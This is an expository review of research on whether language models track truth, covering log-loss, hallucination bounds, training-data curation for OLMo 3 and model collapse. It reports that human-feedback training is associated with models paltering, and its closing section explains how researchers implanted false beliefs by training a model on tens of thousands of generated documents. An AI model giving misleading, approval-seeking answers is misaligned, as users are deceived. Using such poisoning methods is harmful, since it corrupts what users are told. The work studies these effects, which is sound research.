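In one of their examples, a tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist". In another, a model that reads "say that again and see what happens" in a transcript may miss the threat that a person in the room would have heard in the speaker's voice. They also write that a model has no preferences and doesn't care about truth, and that training on human ratings only makes it behave as if it did.

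Some of these are undisputed differences in equipment, but others are claims about what models cannot do, which can be tested. The claim that models work only with associations between words is hard to reconcile with Othello-GPT, which kept track of a board and used it to choose moves. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write that language models lack metacognition entirely. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, concludes more moderately that language models can have metacognition in a functional sense, but that it isn't yet robust and a model may be good at it in one domain and poor in another. A model does have to produce tokens, but the tokens can spell out "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that such phrases are only more text and don't reflect any internal confidence. An investigator could test that by checking whether a model says "I don't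 know" more often on the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

They call the result of the seven differences "epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. The term comes from an earlier study, *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, in which models and non-experts followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, retrieving content and justifying their ratings. The two groups gave similar ratings but relied on different criteria, and the researchers suspected that associations between words were influencing the models.

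There is good evidence that people treat fluent and confident speech as a sign of truth. In a mock trial, jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible, and in another experiment people learned to discount an overconfident eyewitness only with experience. A chatbot can write fluently about subjects on which its answers are unreliable, so its fluency is a poor guide to whether they are true.

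Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate and calibrated. In that case, epistemia means that the user hasn't evaluated the evidence, which doesn't show that the answers fail to track the facts. A passenger who reads a departure board hasn't evaluated the evidence either, and we don't expect her to. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that a model can't deserve trust because it has no beliefs to form or revise. But a departure board has no beliefs either, and passengers reasonably rely on it.

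### Differences of kind or of degree

Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning about plausible language but think that it rests on an unfair comparison. Much of the contrast comes from comparing a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that catch mistakes with a bare model, without the search tools, instructions, users and organisations that surround it in practice. A telescope doesn't perceive and a statistical procedure doesn't understand its variables, yet both contribute to knowledge when people control how they use them and check the results. They would rather ask which operation people have handed to the machine, under what constraints, and who remains responsible for interpreting and verifying the output. They do not conclude that the model understands anything or can take on that responsibility.

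Another published reply to the seven fault lines goes further and treats them as differences of degree in calibration. Any reasoner with limited evidence needs some way to turn confidence into action, such as acting only when confidence is above a threshold. People adjust their confidence through the consequences they live with, while AI systems get theirs from statistical patterns, but on this view both are doing much the same thing. The reply cites formal protocols under which AI systems monitor uncertainty and suspend judgement, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues had called structurally impossible.

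Examples like these refute a claim of impossibility, but they don't show that calibration captures everything important in judgement. The forecaster who gives the same 2% chance of a storm every day is calibrated too. *The Polite Liar* raises the separate problem that calibration may exist only in a probability distribution the user never sees. A model might be well calibrated internally and still state every answer flatly. In Bernard Williams's terms, such a model would have something like accuracy without sincerity, and a user could not tell its strong answers from its weak ones.

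### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith gave a more demanding account of what machines lack. He used "reckoning" to mean calculation in a broad sense, including the pattern-finding that neural networks do well. Judgement, for him, is careful thought by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for acting on the result. Smith took up the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn. He thought a system can judge only if it grasps that there is a world beyond its own representations and defers to that world when the two conflict.

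Suppose a program reads a blood test and reports that a patient is close to death. A doctor who has just seen the patient eating breakfast will suspect that somebody swapped the samples. She treats the report as a claim about the patient, and she rejects it because the patient is obviously well. A program that only relates test results to diagnoses has no basis for doing this, however accurate it is on correctly labelled samples. Smith expected reckoning to become very powerful, and he feared that people would rely on it in situations that call for judgement.

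Engineers can build part of what the doctor does into a machine. A system could compare the blood test with a camera image and ask for a new sample when they disagree. Smith might reply that the system would still only be comparing one representation with another. But the doctor also learns about the patient through her eyes and memory, and she can be fooled too, so it is not obvious why her comparison would count as checking the test against the patient and the machine's would not. Smith's case is more persuasive for situations that nobody planned for. A committed doctor will look for an explanation even if swapped samples never came up in her training. People can find out whether a machine does the same by watching how it responds to surprising evidence.

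### From not caring to not tracking

Many critics draw conclusions about a model's accuracy directly from its lack of concern for truth. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models follow patterns in text and do not track truth conditions. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that because a basic language model only calculates which words are likely to follow which, its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true.

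Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a goal with the means of reaching it. They use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. In its standard form, an agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here P(s) is the probability the agent assigns to state s of the world, and U(a, s) is how much the agent values the outcome of a in that state. Everything the agent wants is in U. But if P is badly wrong, the agent will tend to choose badly by its own standards.

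Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an investor who wants only money. Suppose that investing in a firm will gain her £100 if it succeeds and lose her £100 if it fails, and that she gives success a probability of p. The expected value of investing is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100, so she should invest only if p is above one half. If the firm's prospects collapse and her p stays the same, she will lose money, so wanting money gives her a reason to follow the facts. She can therefore have beliefs about firms even if all she does is maximise profit. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model can likewise track truth even if all it does is predict tokens, since telling truth from falsehood may be a good way to predict them.

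Evolution has produced animals that track some truths because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. An animal that doesn't see the edge of a cliff, for example, has fewer descendants. As a result, human vision responds in great detail to the shapes and positions of things, although no part of the process that produced it was concerned with truth.

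The fit is far from perfect. People tend to hear an approaching sound as closer than a receding one at the same distance, perhaps because reacting too early to a predator is less dangerous than reacting too late. This is a bias, but the perceived distance still depends on the real one. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and colleagues describe a more radical possibility. Suppose that either too little or too much of some resource kills an animal. An animal that perceived only how good each amount was for it would see a shortage and a glut as the same. In their simulations, such animals could outcompete those that perceived the amounts correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann cite similar exceptions, including models in which misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction is an advantage and others in which it is better not to learn from the environment at all.

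Hoffman's example works because the animal's needs stay fixed. If it were sometimes thirsty and sometimes not, the same amount of water would be good one day and bad another, and perceiving the amount would help it on both days. An indirect goal therefore seems most likely to produce truth-tracking when success depends on the same facts in many different ways, and least likely when one simple cue is always enough. Language models have to continue many kinds of text about the same places and people, which is a reason to expect some truth-tracking. But much text repeats errors, and predicting it well can mean repeating them. Levinstein and Herrmann claim only that truth-tracking is a serious possibility, and conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

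### What indifference predicts

A system that follows the truth only as a means to something else can be expected to stop following it when it no longer helps. An investor spending her own money wants accurate beliefs about a firm. If she instead earns a commission for selling its shares to other people, she may still believe the truth about the firm but describe it more favorably. Similarly, a language model may give pleasing answers if its training rewarded approval. *Machine Bullshit* found that training on human feedback was associated with more paltering, which means making statements that are true but misleading.

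A system that is indifferent to truth should also make little effort to get things right where nothing rewards it. A historian who cares about a date will go back to the archive if it looks odd, even if no reviewer would ever notice the mistake. A system without that concern will check only if its training or instructions have given it the habit. Its errors should therefore be most common on questions that nobody checked during training, where one would expect smooth but unreliable answers. If developers instil a general habit of checking, the system will behave in this respect like someone who cares, and its answers will be equally reliable whether or not any concern lies behind the habit.

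Levinstein and Herrmann suggest asking a model to think hard about a sentence such as "Rome is the name of a country", instead of giving it the sentence alone, and then checking whether any internal representation of the sentence's truth has become easier to read. If the model tracks truth as a means to an end, the tracking should become stronger when the task demands it. A person who cares about the truth would presumably be less affected by the wording of the request, although most people also think harder when asked.

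A model's answers are riskiest to rely on when the true answer is likely to differ from the rewarded one, as when a question's wording reveals what the user already thinks. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* warns that people misread agreement between their own intuition and a model's output as mutual confirmation, even when both are wrong. A user learns nothing from a model's agreement if it would have agreed with whatever she thought.

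## What learning to predict text does and does not reward

Pretraining rewards tracking the truth only where doing so helps a language model predict text. Researchers have studied how much it helps, both with proofs and by training small models on text whose errors they control.

### Maximum likelihood

The scoring rule comes from a statistical method called maximum likelihood, which chooses the settings that make the observed data most probable. For a language model with weights θ and a training text of n tokens, the best weights are

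θ* = argmaxθ Σₜ log Pθ(tokenₜ | token₁, …, tokenₜ₋₁)

where "argmax" means the value of θ that makes the sum largest. In practice, engineers minimise the average of −log P, called the log-loss. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 1 costs nothing, while a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69.

Suppose a sentence about a shipwreck ends with "1912" in 70% of its appearances in the training text and with "1913" in the other 30%. A model that gives "1912" a probability of p, and "1913" the rest, has an average loss of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, whichever year the ship sank. A model that minimizes this loss therefore reproduces the frequencies in the text. It can do so separately for each context, so it may learn that encyclopedias mostly give one date and forums the other, but training gives no additional reward for favoring the true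 date.

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth, because unlikely things happen every day, as when somebody wins a lottery, and a lie becomes probable if enough people repeat it. If a training corpus repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a model whose training worked as designed would learn to answer "Berlin".

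The point about repeated lies is hard to dispute, but the one about lotteries is weaker than it looks, because a language model's probabilities depend on what it has just read. A good model should give every ticket a low probability before the draw, but it will give the winner's name a high probability after reading a news report that includes it. Models get improbable truths wrong mainly when the context contains little evidence for them. For example, a model that completes a list of vague symptoms with a common diagnosis will be right about most patients but wrong about the one with a rare disease.

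### How loss and accuracy come apart

Lopez-Paz shows with four cases that a lower loss need not mean more correct answers. Each concerns a question with two possible answers.

| Model's answer | Probability it gave the correct answer | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Right but hesitant | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Wrong but hesitant | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.01 | 4.6 |

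When a model chooses between two answers, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes its top answer from wrong to right but lowers the loss by only 0.04. If that probability instead falls from 0.49 to 0.01, the loss rises by 3.9, even though the top answer was already wrong.

Suppose that model A answers 100 questions with 51% confidence and gets 60 right, while model B answers them with 99% confidence and gets 80 right. A's average log-loss is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.71, or about 0.69. B's is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 4.6, or about 0.93. B has the higher loss, although it is right more often, because its confidence is far above its accuracy. If its confidence were 80%, its loss would fall to 0.50. Log-loss measures accuracy and calibration together, so someone who only wants correct answers can choose the wrong model by relying on it.

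Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, observed this in a transformer trained to report whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They saved a copy of it every 100 training steps and measured each copy's accuracy and perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log-loss. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, copies with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities, so choosing a copy by perplexity would have ruled it out.

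Averaging can also hide a mistake. Veličković and colleagues proved that if a transformer of a common type can copy some string of bits confidently at any length, then once the string is long enough, the model will miscopy a nearly identical one, outputting the familiar string instead and getting one bit wrong. As the string gets longer, the loss on that bit is averaged over more correct bits, so the average loss approaches that of a perfect copy. The same arithmetic applies to a biography in which the model gets one date wrong. If the model's loss on the correct date is 4.6, that adds less than 0.005 to the average loss over 1,000 tokens.

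A network can fit its training data perfectly and still learn a bad rule. In a well-known example that Lopez-Paz retells, engineers train a network to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows are standing on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the network learns to call green pictures cows and beige pictures camels, and it memorises the few exceptions. It makes no errors on the training data, but it misclassifies every new cow on a beach. It fails both of Nozick's tests, because its answer can stay the same when a camel replaces the cow and can change when only the background does.

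### Truth as what stays the same

Lopez-Paz's alternative comes from a later book by Nozick, *Invariances* (2001). In that book, an objective fact is one that stays the same under all "admissible" transformations, such as changes of observer or measuring method. A rod's length is not objective in this sense because, under special relativity, observers moving at different speeds measure different lengths. They all agree on the spacetime interval between two events, ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz². Asking for a second medical opinion is an everyday version of this test. Similarly, if one very large source says that Berlin is the capital of France, we dismiss it when friends, teachers and encyclopedias all contradict it.

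Lopez-Paz illustrates what this means for a learner with three quantities, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

- X₁ = noise with variance e²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance e²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The value of e differs between environments, but the best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is always X₁ itself. The best prediction from both inputs is X₁/(e² + 1) + e²X₂/(e² + 1), so its weights depend on the environment. When e = 1, this formula is the average of X₁ and X₂, and its mean squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. A learner that minimises error in that environment will therefore use X₂, which is an effect of Y and not a cause. If it then moves to an environment where e = 0.1, its error will be about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for X₁ alone.

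The unstable rule can sometimes predict better, however. If e rises to 3, the average has an error of 2.5 and X₁ alone has an error of 9. Looking for what stays the same can show how Y comes about, but someone who only needs a good guess may do better with the unstable rule.

Lopez-Paz also accepts that there is no general list of the changes a true pattern should survive. He helped develop invariant risk minimisation, a training method based on the idea, and reports that there was limited evidence that it worked better than ordinary training. For language models, he sketches a different procedure in which the model answers a question from several perspectives, for example as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. It then keeps what the answers have in common and declines to answer if they share nothing. He notes that the perspectives of one model are not independent sources,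 so they can't expose an error that runs through all of its training text. Finding such an error requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

Invariance is also only half of what tracking requires. An answer that survives irrelevant changes meets Nozick's adherence condition but may still fail his variation condition. For example, a model that answered "Paris" to every question about capitals would be stable, but its answer would stay the same when the correct answer changed. Lopez-Paz encounters this problem with models that keep learning from new data. He warns against requiring patterns to hold across periods, because a learner would then reject anything new.

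The main objection he considers is that more data might make all this unnecessary, because a model that had seen every pattern under every condition could tell which ones are stable. He replies that the world keeps producing new conditions. This reply works well for facts that change and for unfamiliar problems. It is weaker for a fact like the capital of France. Many people have written about that independently, so the most likely answer is also the stable one.

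### Why true text can still produce false answers

A model can also learn to produce falsehoods from text that contains none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves this for hallucinations, which are plausible, confident, false statements by a model. The proof uses the idea that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them.

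Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The training text comes from a distribution p that gives no probability to errors. The trained model generates text x with probability q(x), so its error rate, err, is the total probability that q gives to E. Now suppose an examiner shows the model one text at a time. Half the time it is a valid text drawn from p, and half the time it is an error picked at random from E. We can use the model as a judge by counting a text as "valid" whenever q(x) is greater than 1/|E|. If m is the share of texts that it misjudges, the theorem is

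err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof deals separately with the two ways of misjudging a text:

1. **Errors above the threshold.** The examiner shows each error with probability 1/(2|E|). The model generates each of these with probability greater than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often. So they add at least twice as much to err as to m.
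2. **Valid texts below the threshold.** The examiner shows each with probability p(x)/2, so twice their contribution to m is the share of the training distribution that lies below the threshold. The model generates texts from below the threshold equally often, to within δ. Valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

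Adding the two parts gives the theorem. Pretraining should make δ small, because δ is also the rate at which the loss changes when one scales the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down together. If δ were large, a small rescaling would lower the loss, and training would tend to make that change.

The bound matters most when valid and false statements look alike, as with birthdays. Every person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, and nothing else about a person reveals which is correct. A model can memorise the birthdays it has seen, so the question is how often it will face one it hasn't. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her future sightings will be of species new to her.

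If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats those missing dates as random draws made after training. This doesn't affect the result, because the training text held no information about them. Any guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a calibrated model that always gives a date will get about 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all birthday questions wrong. Most of these errors will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The share of facts that appeared once is only an estimate of how common such questions are.

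The full result includes an allowance for chance. If s is the share of facts seen once and N is the number of training examples, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s = 0.2, δ = 0 and ten billion examples, the guaranteed minimum is 19.3%. With only a million examples it drops to 7.7%, so the rule of thumb "20% seen once, 20% wrong" is a good approximation only when there is a lot of data.

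The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the questions people ask follow the same distribution as those in training. It assumes that each fact is random, with no pattern connecting it to other facts, and can be written in only one way. Finally, it assumes that the model answers from memory and that "I don't know" counts as a valid answer. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the training text is partly false or the questions differ from those in training.

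Calibration is the assumption that matters most for people who use chatbots. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar person would make no errors, but it would be badly miscalibrated, because people who write about a birthday usually know the date. The theorem therefore constrains err and δ together, and a model can avoid hallucinating by departing from the frequencies in its training text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but common scoring rules work against this by rewarding guesses.

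For facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, s is close to zero, and the theorem does not imply that a model must make errors. Models seldom get capitals wrong, but they have often invented books and articles, even though real publications tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here may be a model poorly suited to the task. Their example is an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model has to continue them in the same way. If the correct endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

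Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the bound. They trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before on lists of film facts. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate can be lower than the share seen once because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They then fine-tuned a small transformer on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. This made the model miscalibrated and cut its hallucination rate by about 40%. Two GPT-2 models hallucinated more when examples were repeated late in training, and 8–10% less when they were repeated early. The experiments support the trade-off between calibration and hallucination, but they don't provide a reliable way to exploit it.

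### When the text contradicts itself

Training text contains both true and false answers to the same question. The shipwreck example implies that an ideal predictor would reproduce the mixture, but real networks learn imperfectly and might favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026) tested whether they do in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, by training small transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

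One problem asked the model to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus the errors were random, so the wrong solution might end in 2x + 11. In another, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov then listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced for each problem and calculated

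share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(wrongᵢ))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%, because each problem came with one correct solution and one wrong one.

The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters (weights), scored 59.0% against random errors. The score on a second corpus was 59.4%. The smaller models scored between 18.6% and 44.1% on the main corpus. Small models tend to spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in training, which lowers the score, so these results do not mean that the smaller models favoured false answers.

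Against one consistent false rule, the score was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%, so the models gave the correct rule no advantage over the false one.

Earlier studies usually compared the correct answer with a single wrong one, which makes models look better than they are. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among ten possible errors. It has no preference for the truth, yet it wins every comparison by 0.5 to 0.05. On this kind of test, the 86-million-parameter model picked the correct solution 87.4% of the time. Krestnikov used such comparisons in the first version of his paper, where he reported that going from one false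 rule to two raised the score from 47% to 79%. He took this as evidence that models favour the truth when the false alternative is more complicated. With the new measure, the score went from 47.9% to 47.8%, and he withdrew the claim.

A plausible explanation of the 59.0% is that correct solutions all follow from the same few rules, which a network can learn once and reuse, while it has to memorise each random error separately. A consistent false rule is as easy to learn as a true one. Krestnikov treats this explanation as an interpretation, because both experiments he designed to confirm it turned out to measure something else. But it fits a related experiment with larger models, of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct share was about 55% when errors were unpredictable, and fell to between 43% and 45% when a digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, so that a model could learn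 to predict the mistake. Even then, the models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the particular wrong answer in the corpus, and the drop may only reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic.

The one exception was a corpus in which a single false rule spoiled only the first multiplication in each solution, where the correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Nobody yet knows which features of a false rule determine the outcome. The models were also small and trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

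The 9-point advantage over random errors comes from the way networks learn. Maximum likelihood does not reward it, since a model that fitted this training text perfectly would score 50%. The advantage disappears when the errors form a system, as many human errors do, including folk remedies, conspiracy theories and old scientific doctrines. Errors planted deliberately can also form a system. The proportion of false solutions also matters. When the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models favoured the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, they did so in 90%.

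### Stable loss, changing answers

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found that language models' shift away from relying on superficial patterns during pretraining is far from steady. They studied OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of language models whose developers have released copies saved at many points during pretraining.

One test separates what is true from what sounds true. The prompt contains labeled examples in which the two agree, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", which sounds false and is marked false. The model then judges claims for which they differ. For example, a day on Mercury is longer than a year there, although it sounds wrong, while "Frogs are reptiles" may sound right but is false. As pretraining went on, the models switched back and forth between judging such claims correctly and going by how they sounded.

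The clearest figures come from a separate arithmetic test. The prompt contains solved problems whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem such as 68 − 60. The model can either give the next number in the sequence or do the subtraction and answer 8. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and its results on ordinary benchmarks remained stable over the same period.

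Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. One more training step hardly changed the answers, so the switches were not momentary jitter. The switches also appeared in the underlying probabilities, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. Averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the switching but did not stop it. The researchers suspect that general and superficial methods compete for limited room in the network, and that the most recent training text determines which one the model uses. Larger models used the general method more often but still switched on harder tasks.

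A score of 0% on these prompts shows that two copies of a model with almost the same loss can answer the same question by different methods, only one of which depends on the numbers in the question. It doesn't show that the model had forgotten how to subtract, because the prompts are designed to mislead, and 4 is often a good prediction of what a person would write after 1, 2, 3.

The choice of copy also affected later training. Wen and colleagues took a copy saved at 4.5 trillion tokens, which did well on their tests, and one saved at 4.9 trillion, which did badly, and gave both the same further training in mathematics. The earlier copy then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. In a small follow-up on the arithmetic test, they continued pretraining on text they had selected because it seemed to encourage either calculation or pattern-copying.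 Each selection made the model more consistent in the intended approach, while randomly chosen text left it switching between the two.

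## Choosing and checking the training data

Pretraining gives a language model no extra reward for preferring a true claim to an equally common false one, so what the model learns depends heavily on the text people choose for it. Few developers publish that text, but the Allen Institute for AI does. Its OLMo 3 is one of the model families whose answers Wen and colleagues saw switching during pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the institute's staff built the training set, Dolma 3, in enough detail to show which decisions people made and which they left to programs.

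### Which sources to include

People made the first choices about the data, taking most of the text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and adding academic PDFs, computer code, pages about mathematics, and Wikipedia. They kept only English web pages and PDFs. Their own crawler collected the PDFs and did not bypass paywalls, so research that exists only behind a paywall is missing.

The sources also end at different dates. The web pages run to December 2024, but the Wikipedia copy dates from March 2023. For anything that happened in between, the model could learn only from the pages Common Crawl had captured. A poor choice of sources leaves gaps that developers notice only if somebody asks about the missing material.

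### How to filter and weight them

The staff started with 252.6 billion web documents, too many to read, so they wrote rules for programs to apply. The programs removed pages that were too short, too long or repetitive, contained common spam phrases, or had too few letters, which left 38.8 billion documents. None of these rules tests whether a page is true, so a hoax can pass them all, and a page of accurate measurements may be removed for having too few letters.

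Other programs then removed copies, which cut the collection to 9.7 billion documents. A model tends to reproduce the frequencies in its training text, so without this step a claim pasted onto a thousand sites would count a thousand times. The program that removed near-identical pages kept the most recently crawled version, which favours corrected versions over the originals. But it compared wording, so a rumour that many people have reworded is still counted once for each version.

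Next, a classifier gave each remaining page a quality score. The staff had trained it to tell good examples from general web text. The good examples came from three collections made largely of chatbot replies and from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The score therefore measures how much a page resembles a helpful explanation, and a clear explanation of a false theory can score well. Because the staff discarded the worst-scoring pages and repeated the best up to seven times, the training data can contain several copies of that false explanation.

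To set the proportions, they trained many small models on different mixtures and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to benchmark questions. A program then fitted formulas that predict the scores from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted scores.

| Source | Share of the text collected | Share of the final mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% |
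| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematics web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% |

People supply their knowledge of what is true at this step, through the benchmark answers. Their choice of benchmarks also affects the mixture. When the staff substituted question sets that emphasised mathematics, code or general knowledge, the program selected mixtures that favoured those abilities.

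A poor choice of training data can lower a model's scores in one area even as they rise in another. The base version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 30.7 on code, up from 10.4 for its predecessor, OLMo 2, but its score on *Jeopardy!* quiz questions fell from 70.8 to 60.4. Much else changed between the two models, so the data mixture may not be the cause, but the drop still matters to anyone choosing between them for factual questions.

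### How much machine-written text to admit

After the main stage of pretraining, OLMo 3's developers trained it on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve particular skills. They labelled about 57% of this text as synthetic, meaning that a program or another model had written or rewritten it. Part of it was web pages about mathematics that another model, Qwen3, had rewritten. To decide whether to include these pages, the developers gave a copy of OLMo 3 some extra training, half on the rewritten pages and half on ordinary web text. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 27.4 points. This is good evidence about school mathematics, but such a trial can't detect errors on subjects that the benchmarks don't cover.

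The best-known danger of training models on machine-written text is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. When each model trains on the output of the one before, the rarer kinds of text disappear and the models get worse. Suppose one in every thousand sentences a model writes mentions a certain rare disease. A sample of 1,000 sentences will leave the disease out about 37% of the time, and a successor trained only on such a sample cannot learn that the disease exists.

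Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse happens because developers throw the original data away. A simple case shows why this matters. A first model estimates people's average height from T real people whose heights have variance σ², so its error has variance σ²/T. It then generates T new heights around its estimate, and a second model learns from those alone, which adds another σ²/T. After k generations the variance of the error is

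kσ²/T

Now suppose that each model also keeps all the earlier data. In generation i, the new heights are only a fraction 1/i of the total, so they add only σ²/(i²T). The variance after k generations is

(σ²/T) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

and this never exceeds 1.65σ²/T. With 100 real people and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the typical error starts at 0.7 cm. After 100 generations, it is 7 cm if each model discards the earlier data and 0.9 cm if each keeps it.

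Keeping the data stops the decline in this example, but the generated heights don't improve the model. The last model has 10,000 heights and is slightly less accurate than the first was with 100. If all 10,000 had come from real people, its typical error would be 0.07 cm. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the models that kept their data have collapsed too, so part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means.

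Later work has also qualified Gerstgrasser's reply. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even when data accumulate, avoiding collapse depends on further mathematical conditions. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors kept building up in diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, when only 10% of each round's training data was fresh.

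A more promising remedy is to check the machine-written text. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a model generates new questions and a stronger labeller supplies verified answers, which adds information that the generator may not have had. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that such remedies rely on developers controlling the whole loop of generation and training, knowing which model wrote the text or having correct labels. A company that collects text from the open web may have none of these.

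### How to record where the text came from

Developers can keep the original data only if they know which data are original. The institute's staff kept documents from each source separate when they prepared and published the data for the first model in the family, described in *OLMo* (2024). People decide which details to record, and programs attach them to billions of documents. If a source later proves unreliable, developers can find its documents and leave them out of the next model's training data. Without such records, they may have no way to trace a false answer to its source.

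Records can also be falsely reassuring. *Olmo 3* describes the data for the main stage of pretraining as "natural", but it includes web pages from as late as two years after ChatGPT's release, so chatbots must have written some of them. "Natural" can only mean that nobody generated the text for pretraining.

### Planting false facts on purpose

To measure how false documents affect a language model, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they had a second model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented the claim as true. They then trained the first model on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

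One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers then asked the model for smart oven code and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, to see whether it would use the false figure without being asked about it directly. Across the 24 claims, the models usually used what they had learned. Most of the false beliefs also persisted when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false, and after four turns of counterarguments from a second model. The researchers compared this training with training on paraphrases of a single description, and found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the models applied the claims so widely.

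Models learned claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training conditions were also unusually favourable to a falsehood, because one claim filled half of the model's most recent training text, while a false claim on the web competes with much more other text.

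The damage may extend beyond the planted claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including some the researchers had made up, such as the "Ondari River". Models trained on documents about a single false fact got worse at telling real things from invented ones. Their scores on three standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

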